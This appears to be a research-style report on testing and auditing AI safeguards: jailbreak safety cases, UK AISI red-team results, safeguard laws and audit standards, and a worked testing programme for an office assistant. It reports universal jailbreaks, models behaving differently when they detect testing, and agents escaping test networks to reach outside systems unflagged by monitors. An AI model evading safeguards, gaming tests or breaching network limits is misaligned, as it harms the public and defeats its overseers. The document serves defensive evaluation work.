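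This is a good answer for the typical attacker, but less good for the luckiest or most persistent of a very large number. The safety case claims only that testers are more competent than novices on average. A popular assistant has millions of users, and one of them may find a weakness that 20 contractors missed. The team addresses this by continuing to test after release, when testers can also use jailbreaks that other users find. The safety case also does not cover attackers with real expertise, so the developer has to show separately that the assistant wouldn't help them enough to matter.

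The model has to behave the same way in the tests as it does in use. Clymer and colleagues considered deliberate deception implausible here, partly because the models of early 2025 did not seem able to sustain it through safety testing. A developer would have to check this again for each new model. UK AISI reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs that models were underperforming on purpose. It found none, but in a few cases the model detected that it was being tested and behaved differently.

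### When one person shares a jailbreak

The effort that testers measure protects the public only if every attacker has to make it. Once someone posts a working universal jailbreak, anyone else can copy it in minutes. In the invented example, the added damage would then rise towards $17.75 million a year, the figure without safeguards.

Clymer and colleagues accept this but argue that the risk takes time to rise. They simulated a product whose safeguards suddenly failed completely. Attackers partway through a project sped up but still had work to do, and the risk took three months to cross the limit. A developer that repaired the safeguards or restricted access within a month would therefore have acted in time.

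The three-month figure comes from example settings, so another threat could give a much shorter time. The team also assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people try. That seems optimistic, because news of an easy method could attract people who would never have looked for one.

The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, but the developer's month begins when it identifies the rising risk, which leaves about two months to notice. That is plenty of time to find a jailbreak on a public forum, but a small group that kept its method private might stay hidden for longer. The proposed safeguards include cash rewards for reporting jailbreaks and buying them on black markets once a novice could afford them, but both help only if somebody is willing to report or sell.

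### How uncertain the harm estimates are

Testing can measure how long it takes to get past a filter, but experts have to estimate how many people will try to make a pathogen next year and how much damage one of them would do. Much of the other evidence in the example safety case also comes from expert judgement, including the evidence that the requests are representative and that the model's assumptions are cautious.

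Errors in these inputs multiply. If the true number of attempts and damage per success could each be higher or lower than assumed by up to a factor of three, the damage estimated at $3.5 million in the example could be anywhere from about $0.4 million to $31.5 million. The company's $5 million limit is well inside that range, so the estimate alone could not justify releasing the assistant.

Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They concede that some of its assumptions are false, including the assumption that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than no model, and that a developer can choose cautious values for the parameters. But they warn that too much caution would be "crying wolf" and would burden companies for no benefit.

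A comparison that does not need the most doubtful inputs is more reliable. In the invented example, the safeguards remove about 80% of the damage that the unprotected assistant would add. That percentage does not depend on the number of attempts or on how much damage each success causes, but it does depend on the assumed success curves and on how long attackers persist. A developer could use this comparison to choose between two filters, but not to decide whether the better one is good enough. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, UK AISI presents the safety case as one possible way to get from test results to a decision and expects developers to adapt it.

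### What the institute's attacks have found

By December 2025, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems gave answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The institute also reported how long its experts needed to find the jailbreaks, and some figures for later models have since appeared.

| System | Safeguards attacked | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
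|---|---|---|
| Unnamed system | Biology | 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness |
| Unnamed system released six months later | Biology | More than 7 hours, using a new method |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Within hours, for some of the jailbreaks |

The 40-fold difference between the first two rows is good evidence that a developer can make its safeguards much harder to break. But the institute does not say whether both systems came from the same company, and two systems are too few to show a trend.

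The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks where the model acted over several steps, according to The Decoder. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before launch, citing OpenAI's system card. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. No post on UK AISI's blog up to late October 2026 announces a system that withstood this kind of attack.

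Progress has been uneven. Xander Davies of UK AISI reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that it took about five hours to break a model's biology safeguards and ten minutes to break those for other harmful content. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some developers' recent systems. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack, and the institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort developers put into safeguards.

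Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, according to Davies. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its trained refusals and switch off additional filters. The developer cannot repair or restrict access to copies that other people already have, so the last two options in the safety case are not available.

The times in the table show how long an expert took to find one method, whereas the curves that Clymer and colleagues call for would show how long a novice takes to get a series of useful answers. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than an expert. If a novice needed 20 times as long as the expert who spent seven hours, that would be 140 hours, or 20 seven-hour working days, followed by unrestricted access to every answer. This corresponds to the last column of the table in the invented example, where the safeguards remove only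 about a third of the added damage and the company cannot release its assistant. Account bans could add to the delay, and a tip from another user could remove nearly all of it.

Expert hours may also become a worse measure as attackers automate. In February 2026, UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program does most of the searching, testers also need to report how many attempts it made, how much the computing cost, and how many accounts an attacker would have lost.

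## Who is required to test, and who checks the tests

UK AISI's principles are advice that developers can ignore, but some governments have passed laws. Industry bodies and US agencies have issued voluntary guidance, and several AI companies made public promises in September 2026. The table compares these measures. A "frontier" developer trains the most advanced models, which the US state laws define by the computing power used in training.

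| | Who must test | Which controls | Against what standard | Who sees the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Controls Matrix**, Cloud Security Alliance | Nobody; companies choose to adopt it | 247 security and governance objectives for AI in the cloud | The alliance's description of each control | The assessor, and customers if the company publishes an entry in the alliance's registry |
| **NIST control overlays** | Nobody | Security controls for AI systems | No draft yet for chatbots or agents | Depends on who adopts them |
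| **US agencies' incident practices** | Nobody; advice for companies that train or test advanced agents | Network limits, monitors and shutdown | Boundaries that the company sets | Outside auditors the company works with |
| **EU AI Act and Code of Practice** | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Measures against large-scale risks | Up-to-date evaluation methods; for those who sign the code, resistance to attack | The EU's AI Office; the public gets some summaries |
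| **California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act** | Large frontier developers | Measures against catastrophic risk | The developer's own published framework | The public, through published reports; the state, through incident reports |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Large frontier developers, with an outside audit every year from 2028 | Measures against catastrophic risk | The developer's own published framework | The auditor and the state; the public gets a redacted summary |
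| **Company promises, September 2026** | The companies that made them | Internal controls | None that anyone can enforce | Auditors and evaluators the company lets in |

Only the EU's rules come close to requiring proof that a control works. The state laws mainly require a developer to write down a procedure and follow it. None of the laws in the table would have made Microsoft test its Copilot rule, because they cover disasters, not leaked email.

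### One access control, from specification to audit

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) is an industry association that publishes security standards. Version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix comes with a questionnaire of 320 questions, which a company can use to assess itself or a supplier, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). A company picks the controls that fit its role, such as building models, selling applications or using them.

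Control IAM-18 restricts AI agents to the tools they need for the task. The office assistant in the first section may draft email but not send it, so under IAM-18 its account should have no permission to send.

For companies that sell applications, Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* gives the auditor six things to confirm:

- The company has written policies on access to agents.
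- Only authorised staff can configure, deploy and run them.
- No single person controls an agent's set-up, credentials and execution.
- The company stores agents' credentials securely, changes them regularly and monitors their use.
- It logs what agents do and try to reach, and someone reviews the logs.
- Emergency overrides follow a documented approval procedure.

These are sensible checks, but most concern the people who run the agent. The auditor never compares the agent's tools with those its task requires, or attempts a forbidden tool call. The company could pass all six checks even if the assistant's account were able to send email. A log review might reveal the problem, but only after the assistant had sent an email. The auditor could close this gap by using the agent's own credentials to call every tool it should not have and confirming that the system refuses.

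The guides for other roles repeat the specification for IAM-18, but their audit steps cover consent and identity instead of tool permissions. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) has the auditor check that the developer obtained users' consent before training on sensitive material. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) covers whether models respect users' consent preferences, and *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)*, for companies that connect models to other services, covers removing users' identities after they withdraw consent. These steps seem to belong to a different control, perhaps because of an editing mistake.

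CSA tells auditors to use their professional judgement and adapt the procedures, so a good auditor would probably notice, but someone in a hurry could complete the checklist without noticing.

The matrix is better on content filters. For both input and output filters, the guide for model developers calls for regular red-teaming, improvements based on the findings, and measurements of how well the filter works. Another control has auditors verify that the developer retested a model after repairing it, under attack where relevant. OpenAI's account of the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT agent doesn't mention this step. But the guide sets no minimum effort and no pass mark, so an afternoon of red-teaming could satisfy it.

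CSA also calls for an independent assessment at least once a year. In its guide for customers, it warns them not to rely only on their suppliers' audits and advises them to make sure that the people who manage an AI system do not control its assessment. A buyer who sees a company in CSA's registry should find out whether the entry is based on a self-assessment or an outside audit, and ask for the test results behind it. CSA is preparing an annex on catastrophic risks. The first public registry entries under it are planned for the second half of 2027, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance* (2026).

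### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST has a large general catalogue of security controls, and SP 800-53A explains how to assess them. For AI, NIST is preparing overlays. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines these as fully specified sets of controls, with guidance, that adapt the catalogue to a particular use. An overlay for office assistants could save each company from having to work out which controls apply to a chatbot that reads files.

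That overlay does not exist yet. The project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five planned uses, including assistants built on language models, single agents and groups of agents. As of the page's 20 October 2026 update, NIST had issued a concept paper (August 2025) and an annotated outline (January 2026) for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or score things. NIST renamed the project in the October update because a 29 September executive order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

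Even the finished overlays will probably leave out much of what a content filter does, because NIST designed them to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Those goals fit a rule on who can open a payroll file much better than a filter that blocks threatening letters.

### What the laws ask developers to prove

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm to evaluate those models, including by attacking them, and to reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold is a tenth of the US states', so the Act covers more models.

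The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter requires signatories to have safeguards that can withstand attacks such as jailbreaks, and to evaluate whether those safeguards work as planned and how easy they are to get around. Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they look for evaluators and find none. They report the results to the EU's AI Office.

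In an auditor's terms, the code calls for tests of both design and operation. Its weakness is that it requires safeguards to be "sufficiently" robust, so a company and the AI Office could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the filter passed.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require less. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups them with parts of the EU act as laws that make developers assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. New York amended its act to follow much the same template as California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A reader of the resulting documents can learn what a developer promises to do about weapons misuse, but not necessarily whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

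Illinois has used the same template but added an auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains that its main duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. From 2028, such a company must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it:

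- decides when a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- applies safeguards and reviews whether they are adequate before release
- uses independent third parties to evaluate the risks and the effectiveness of the safeguards
- handles risks from models it uses only internally.

The third item is about proof that controls work, but the company only has to describe how it gets that proof. The yearly audit then covers the company's compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

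The value of the Illinois audit depends on a standard that the audited company writes. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an outside firm will test the developer's biology filter on 2,000 stored prompts before each release, and that the filter must block 95% of them. The filter blocks 97%, the developer releases the model, and a skilled attacker finds a universal jailbreak the next day. The auditor could correctly report that the developer had complied. If the developer had instead promised 200 hours of attacks by people who could revise them, an audit confirming compliance would be much better evidence about the filter.

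Starting in January 2027, the act also bans material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or compliance, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. A developer that called its filter robust while hiding a known jailbreak might break that rule even if it had followed its framework exactly. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that only the state's Attorney General can seek fines, which are limited to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the smallest company under the audit rule has more than $1 million in daily revenue.

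### Who checks the auditor

Under the Illinois act, an AI developer hires its own auditor. The act includes standards meant to ensure that auditors have the right expertise and no financial conflicts of interest, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). This would exclude an auditor who owns shares in the developer, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to avoid a bad finding.

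Listed companies also pay their own financial auditors, but the PCAOB writes the standards for those audits and inspects the audit firms. An auditor checking a biology filter has no equally settled method, so two honest auditors could do very different amounts of work.

Two California bills from 2025 took different approaches to this. Early versions of SB 813 would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some legal protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with a way to report misconduct. A register would make an auditor's record easier to trace, but would do little about weak methods. When Illinois passed SB 315, neither bill had given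 California a similar audit duty.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued in 2024 that outside testers need access, independence, expertise and resources (*Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*). The cases in earlier sections support this list. GAO was independent but lacked inside access. UK AISI had inside access but helped improve some of the safeguards it was testing, a problem that a rule on financial conflicts alone would not cover.

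Somebody also has to be able to check the auditor's work. Lawyers' accounts of the Illinois act differ on how much of the audit report the state sees. According to National Law Review, state agencies receive the full report and the public gets a redacted summary. According to Hunton, the state's version is also summarised and redacted. An agency with only a redacted summary could confirm that an audit took place but not whether the attacks used in it were good tests.

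### Promises and what has happened so far

OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and called it one of the country's strongest laws on frontier AI safety. On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, the company released a voluntary Frontier Governance Framework designed to fit the rules in all three states, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. This suggests that state laws can change a developer's written policies before the laws take effect, but it is not yet evidence about the developer's filters.

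In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company ("embedded evaluators"), and OpenAI pledged to do the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies signed an accord with the White House. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

A filter may change many times between yearly audits, a weakness that embedded evaluators could fix. How much they can establish will depend on whether they can choose which controls to test and publish bad results, and whether the company can remove them. In 2025, the companies themselves published nearly all the details of what UK AISI and CAISI had found.

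Most outside checking has yet to happen. Illinois does not require an audit until 2028, and an announcement that evaluators will get access does not show whether the controls work. For now, the best evidence about particular controls comes from tests that no US law requires, including Anthropic's bounties, GAO's undercover work and the government institutes' attacks.

### Models that never leave the company

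Much of the testing described in earlier sections concerned products on sale. But a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, with fewer safeguards, while giving it more access to company code and networks than any customer would.

Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters in September 2026 that models inside AI companies have not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that the companies have not deployed internal safeguards (Gioino 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). He suggested this may have contributed to recent incidents, but did not name one. Statements from OpenAI and Anthropic support part of his claim. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag their actions. Anthropic said its models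 were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they gained access to three organisations' systems.

Capability evaluations may require testers to switch off refusals, but that makes it more important to test the network limits and the monitoring.

Illinois does partly cover internal use. A company's framework must describe how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it manages the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But it has to publish a report on a new model only when it releases the model, so a model it never releases requires no public report. Companies must also report when a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, but only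 if this happens outside a controlled test. It is unclear how that would apply to a test that everyone wrongly believed was sealed off.

Federal advice is more specific about these situations. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and evaluate advanced agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes advice to set up controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists several steps that would have addressed the summer's failures:

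- Have people and AI systems attack the controls before using them.
- Attack the monitors too.
- Plant markers that reveal when an agent has gone beyond its permitted area.
- After an incident, confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown all work before restarting any agent.
- Have outside auditors assess the controls and the monitoring.

These tests check whether controls work, so the advice is stronger in substance than the Illinois act. However, the advice has no legal force. A state could combine the two by requiring developers to include such tests in their frameworks, where an auditor would have to check them.

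### Should independent tests be compulsory?

The main argument for mandatory testing is that developers have missed serious failures in their own controls. Anthropic took about three months to discover that its models had reached real organisations. Companies also bear only part of the harm when a safeguard fails. Under a voluntary system, the developer most in need of an outside test can decline it. One that accepts a long test may lose time to a rival that doesn't, a disadvantage that a legal duty would remove.

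Opponents can reply that testing methods are immature. GovAI found no agreed way to judge safeguards against biological misuse, and a legislature that wrote a test into law today might choose a fixed set of prompts, which developers would soon train against. This is a strong argument against a legal pass mark for content filters, but a much weaker one against a pass mark for access rules and sealed networks, where the correct result of an enforcement test is not in dispute.

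Cost is a weaker objection for the companies these laws cover. Anthropic paid $95,000 in rewards in its first bounty programme, about one five-thousandth of the revenue at which the Illinois audit duty starts. Staff time and computing would add a great deal to that, but a company of this size could afford it. A small firm selling an office assistant could not easily pay experts to attack its product for months, which is one reason to set duties by company size. Finding enough skilled testers may be harder than paying them, because few people can break a well-defended filter and the number of models to test is expected to grow. Mondaq cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed the 10²⁶ threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

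A compulsory audit could also do harm if customers take "compliant" to mean "safe". The risk is greatest when the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own procedure. Publishing the scope and limits of the auditor's tests would reduce this risk, and companies can do that without releasing any working attacks.

Secrecy is harder to resolve, because an auditor may have to withhold its attacks from the public, as GAO did, but it can still share them with the regulator. A state agency with the full report and a few skilled testers could rerun a sample of the auditor's attacks and add some of its own. This would give the agency the kind of evidence that the PCAOB ranks highest, and an auditor who expected such a check would have less reason to be lenient.

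## A testing programme for one assistant, worked through

In most of the cases so far, a control that somebody trusted failed in a place, at a time or against an attacker that no test had covered. Microsoft's Copilot rule worked in the inbox but not in Sent Items. According to the instructions for Anthropic's cyber exercises, there was no internet access, but the practice machines could reach the internet. Defences that stopped most stored attacks failed once attackers revised those attacks.

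Some of these failures would have been easier to find than others. One planted email could have exposed the fault in Copilot, and one attempted connection could have exposed the fault in the practice networks, but the one serious hole in Anthropic's latest filter took 30 hours to find. A company with an AI assistant therefore needs quick but complete checks of its access rules and longer statistical testing of its content filter.

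### Four common faults and two more

A second SC Media article, from October 2026, describes four faults in how organisations test AI systems. It contains no data and its examples are hypothetical, so the cases above are a useful check on its claims.

One mistake is to test whether the model resists hostile prompts without checking which documents the search system retrieves. The Copilot case partly fits this pattern, because the labelled emails should have been excluded whatever the model did, but exposing them took no hostile prompt. Testers should therefore ask ordinary questions as well as the queries SC Media recommends, which are designed to cross a boundary.

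Testing only at launch is another mistake. SC Media describes a hypothetical system that passed its tests six months ago and has since gained three document stores and two outside connections. UK AISI made a similar mistake when it kept allowing open internet access as the models it tested grew more capable.

SC Media also criticises reports that list findings by type of attack without showing which controls the testers covered. The cases offer less evidence on this, since outsiders rarely see a company's full test reports. SC Media's own articles also leave coverage unclear, because both refer to six areas to test but the one that sets them out describes only five.

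The last fault is testing the model but not whether the restrictions on it are enforced. The practice networks are the clearest example, because nothing enforced the isolation described in the instructions.

A team could avoid all four faults and still approve a bad filter. Its test attacks may be too weak, as they were in the original tests of most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke. Or the team may count only missed attacks and overlook the harmless requests that the filter blocks, which were about 44% of ordinary traffic for Anthropic's prototype.

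### The assistant and its controls

This example uses an invented engineering company with 400 staff. Its assistant searches six sources of company files, edits files and drafts email, but is not allowed to send it. A supplier provides the model and the content filter. Testing starts with an inventory of the controls.

| Control | What it should prevent | How to test it | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
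| Sign-in | Use by people who have left or changed jobs | Every case | IT manager |
| File permissions | Answers drawn from files the user may not open | Every case | Head of records |
| Tool permissions | Sending email, or editing files without permission | Every case | IT manager |
| Content filter | Threats against an identifiable person | Every route, then a sample of prompts | Product manager |
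| The model's refusals | The same threats | A sample of prompts | Product manager |
| Logs and suspensions | Repeated misuse | Staged misuse from a test account | Security manager |

The tester checks sign-in first because the file permissions depend on it. They try to sign in with the accounts of an employee who left yesterday, an HR officer who has moved to sales and a suspended employee.

The inventory also records what each control covers. An October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering*, which describes the filter in its Azure OpenAI service, listed eight languages in which Microsoft had trained and tested the main filter models. It also said that the filter checked the user's latest message for harmful content, and that an optional check for planted instructions worked on text that the customer's application had marked as a document. A company using the filter at that time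 needed to find out whether its application added those marks. Microsoft told customers to do their own testing in all cases.

Each owner needs the authority and budget to repair their control. The tester should report to none of the owners, and could come from internal audit or an outside firm. The tester writes the prompts, keeps them secret from the owners, marks the results and decides whether a repair has worked. The owners supply the logs and a copy of the system that the tester can safely break.

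### Requirements and pass marks

For access, the company adopts this requirement:

> For every role, source, folder and action, the assistant permits exactly what the access table permits, no matter how the user words the request.

The pass mark is zero wrongly permitted actions. A wrongly refused action also needs a repair, but it does not delay the launch.

The filter must meet the invented requirement from the first section. It must block at least 95% of threats and no more than 1% of harmless requests, and a request must stop if the filter does not return a result within two seconds.

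The company also has to decide how to count requests that the filter refers to a person for review. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that counting referrals as misses instead of catches reversed five conclusions about controls that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. The company counts a referral as a block only if the assistant withholds its answer until someone has reviewed the request.

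### From 72 cells to 360

The access table covers four roles, six sources and three actions: listing file names, reading contents (which includes summarising them) and editing. That gives 4 × 6 × 3 = 72 cells, each with an expected answer of allow or deny.

| Source | Contractor | Employee | HR officer | Finance officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | List, read | List, read | List, read, edit | List, read |
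| Project files | List, read | List, read, edit | List, read | List, read |
| Customer contracts | None | List, read | None | List, read, edit |
| Payroll | None | None | List, read | List, read, edit |
| Personnel records | None | None | List, read, edit | None |
| Board papers | None | None | None | List |

The table allows 32 actions and denies 40. The department responsible for each source decides the table's entries for that source. If the tester copied the expected answers from the current settings, the test would treat any mistakes in those settings as correct.

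Suppose each source has five folders: current, drafts, shared, archive and deleted. Testing every folder raises the total to 360 cells, of which 160 should allow access and 200 should deny it if all five folders follow the same rule. The extra work is worthwhile because a fault may affect only some folders, as Copilot's did. If two of a source's five folders were faulty, a tester who tried one at random would miss the problem 60% of the time. A script that takes ten seconds per cell can finish all 360 in an hour.

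As with the planted emails for Copilot, the tester puts a document in each of the 30 folders, with different invented facts in its title and text. Each test in which an account is refused a document needs a matching test in which a permitted account reads it successfully. Nobody may read board papers through the assistant, so the tester needs a temporary account with permission to read them that way.

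### Testing enforcement

The script runs the cells twice. The first run, the enforcement test, bypasses the model and sends each request straight to the file system, over the assistant's own connection and with the test user's identity. The second run makes the same requests to the assistant in ordinary language.

If the file system refuses a request but the assistant still reveals the planted fact, the assistant has another route to the file's contents, such as a search index that ignores permissions. If the file system permits a forbidden request and the assistant declines it, the cell still fails, because only the model's refusal protects the file.

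Relying on that discretion is risky. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested models on turning questions into database queries while respecting each user's permissions. Models that leaked less tended to refuse too much, and those that answered more freely risked breaking the rules.

The timing of permission checks also matters. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of ways to protect systems that search documents before answering, cites Namboothiri's finding that fetching passages before checking permissions exposed unauthorised material in 86.1% of basic queries. In other work the survey cites, checking permissions inside the database eliminated leaks between customers who shared a system. The 86.1% figure presumably depends on how much of the collection was off limits to the test users, so it does not predict another company's leak rate. It is still a good reason to inspect what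 the search returns as well as what the assistant writes.

Some access failures do not show up in any of the 360 cells. For example, an HR officer is allowed to read payroll files and edit the staff handbook. If she asks the assistant to add a payroll summary to the handbook, both steps are permitted, but every employee can then read the salaries. The company has to decide whether the assistant should refuse, then test the whole sequence.

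Shared chats create a similar problem. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that retrieval must respect the permissions of everyone in the conversation, not only those of the person asking. Four roles make six mixed pairs, so testing each pair against each source adds 36 tests. The assistant should use a file only if both people are allowed to read it.

The email tool needs its own test. The script uses the assistant's credentials to try to send a message to an address the tester owns. The mail system should reject the message, and the inbox should stay empty.

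### Filter outages

The filter test first checks whether the filter runs at all. Klymok (2025), a customer writing on Microsoft's support forum, reported setting up a filter and trying to trigger every category, both in the test page and through the programming interface, without success. The post is unverified and the fault may have been in the customer's own set-up, but one prompt per category was enough to reveal a problem.

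A filter can also stop working later. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering". The response has the usual success code, and the only sign that filtering didn't happen is an error message in the content_filter_results field. A company using this service would break the two-second requirement unless its own application checked that field and withheld the answer.

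The tester replaces the filter with a stand-in program that fails in three ways: it returns an error, takes ten seconds to reply, or replies with text that is not a verdict. For each failure, the tester sends a harmless request and confirms that no answer reaches the user. Stopping requests when the filter fails means that an outage at the supplier would leave 400 people without their assistant. A company that found this unacceptable could let requests through during an outage, but it would have to change the requirement and openly accept the risk.

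### Breaking a control on purpose

A test that cannot fail can't show whether a control works, so the tester switches off each control in the test copy and checks that the results get worse. For file permissions, the tester gives the contractor account access to one payroll folder. If the script still reports 360 correct cells, the script is broken. For the filter, the tester sends the harmful prompts with the filter off. If the model refuses nearly all of them, a good score with the filter on is little evidence that the filter works.

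Alotaibi and Ahmed used the same check in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) and found several idle defences. They tested seven safeguards on an older open model, running each on 800 attack prompts. Two of the safeguards, a filter for unlikely text and a detector that read the model's internal activity, blocked no prompts and changed no answers. They recommend always including a run with no defence.

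### What 300 clean results show

If the tester sends the filter 300 requests for threats and it blocks them all, the true miss rate *p* could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The tester can therefore give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the miss rate.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same answer. It puts the bound at about 3/*n* after *n* trials with no failures. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which recommends the rule to surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. The bound is much weaker with small samples. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which concerns a different kind of AI evaluation, calculates that zero events in 20 trials still allow a rate of up to 13.9%.

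The 1% figure rests on several assumptions:

- The 300 requests are a random sample of the kind of request the claim is about.
- Each result is independent of the others.
- The tester recognises every miss.
- The filter in use is the same as the one in the test.

Prompt collections often violate the second assumption, because many prompts are rewordings of the same few goals. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security vendor's research arm, applies a standard correction, which Kaur treats as an approximation. If prompts come in groups of *m* and results within a group have correlation *r*, the correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 30 goals in ten wordings each and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 300 prompts count as about 158 independent ones and the upper bound rises to roughly 1.9%.

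The third assumption is easy to overlook. A tester who searches answers for the word "threat" will miss a threatening letter that never uses the word. Medical trials have the same problem. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

The company allows its filter to miss up to 5% of threats. To be 95% confident that the filter blocks at least 95%, the tester can accept at most eight misses in 300. A filter that blocked exactly 95% would pass only about 3% of the time. This pass mark is demanding, because even a filter that blocks 98% would fail about 15% of the time. For harmless requests, the equivalent pass mark is at most 20 wrongful blocks in 3,000. The tester can use real requests for this, after removing names and any harmful requests.

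### Repeated attempts and determined attackers

An employee can try more than once, so a 1% miss rate per attempt understates the chance that one eventually gets through. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Attempts may not be independent, though. An identical request sent 100 times may get the same verdict each time, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may have a much higher chance than 63%.

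This is also why random trials do not put an upper limit on an adaptive attacker's success rate. They estimate the average miss rate over the tester's prompts, and an attacker does not choose prompts at random. A filter might miss 1% of requests because it misses everything in one particular disguise and nothing else. An attacker who finds that disguise will succeed every time, even though three hundred random prompts could contain no example of it.

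Kaur argues that a whole attack campaign should count as one trial, even if the expert sends 100 revised messages, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones. If five separate experts each fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate of similar experts is 45%. Most companies could not afford enough campaigns to bring the bound close to 1%.

Even so, a few campaigns can be good evidence if the attackers break weak filters much more often than strong ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, attackers would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the attackers would instead break a safe system 85% of the time, a failed campaign lowers those odds by only a third. In practice nobody knows these rates exactly, but the tester can estimate how often the attackers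 break an unsafe system by having them try a filter with known holes.

The engineering company could reasonably start with two or three skilled people working for several days each. The record should include their hours, the feedback they received and the number of messages they sent.

### What a second layer adds

The company may hope that the model will refuse whatever the filter misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers but nobody says how much each layer helps.

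If two layers miss a share *p*₁ and *p*₂ of attacks, and their misses have correlation *r*, the share that gets past both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

For two layers that each miss 5%, this gives a combined miss rate between 0.25% when *r* is 0 and 5% when *r* is 1, the same range as in the ChatGPT agent example. The rate could fall below 0.25% only if attacks that beat the first layer were less likely than others to beat the second.

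Yang's measurements suggest where real systems fall in this range. He tested 560 actions that an agent should not have been allowed to take, such as deleting a live database. Two AI models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% alone. The rules and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

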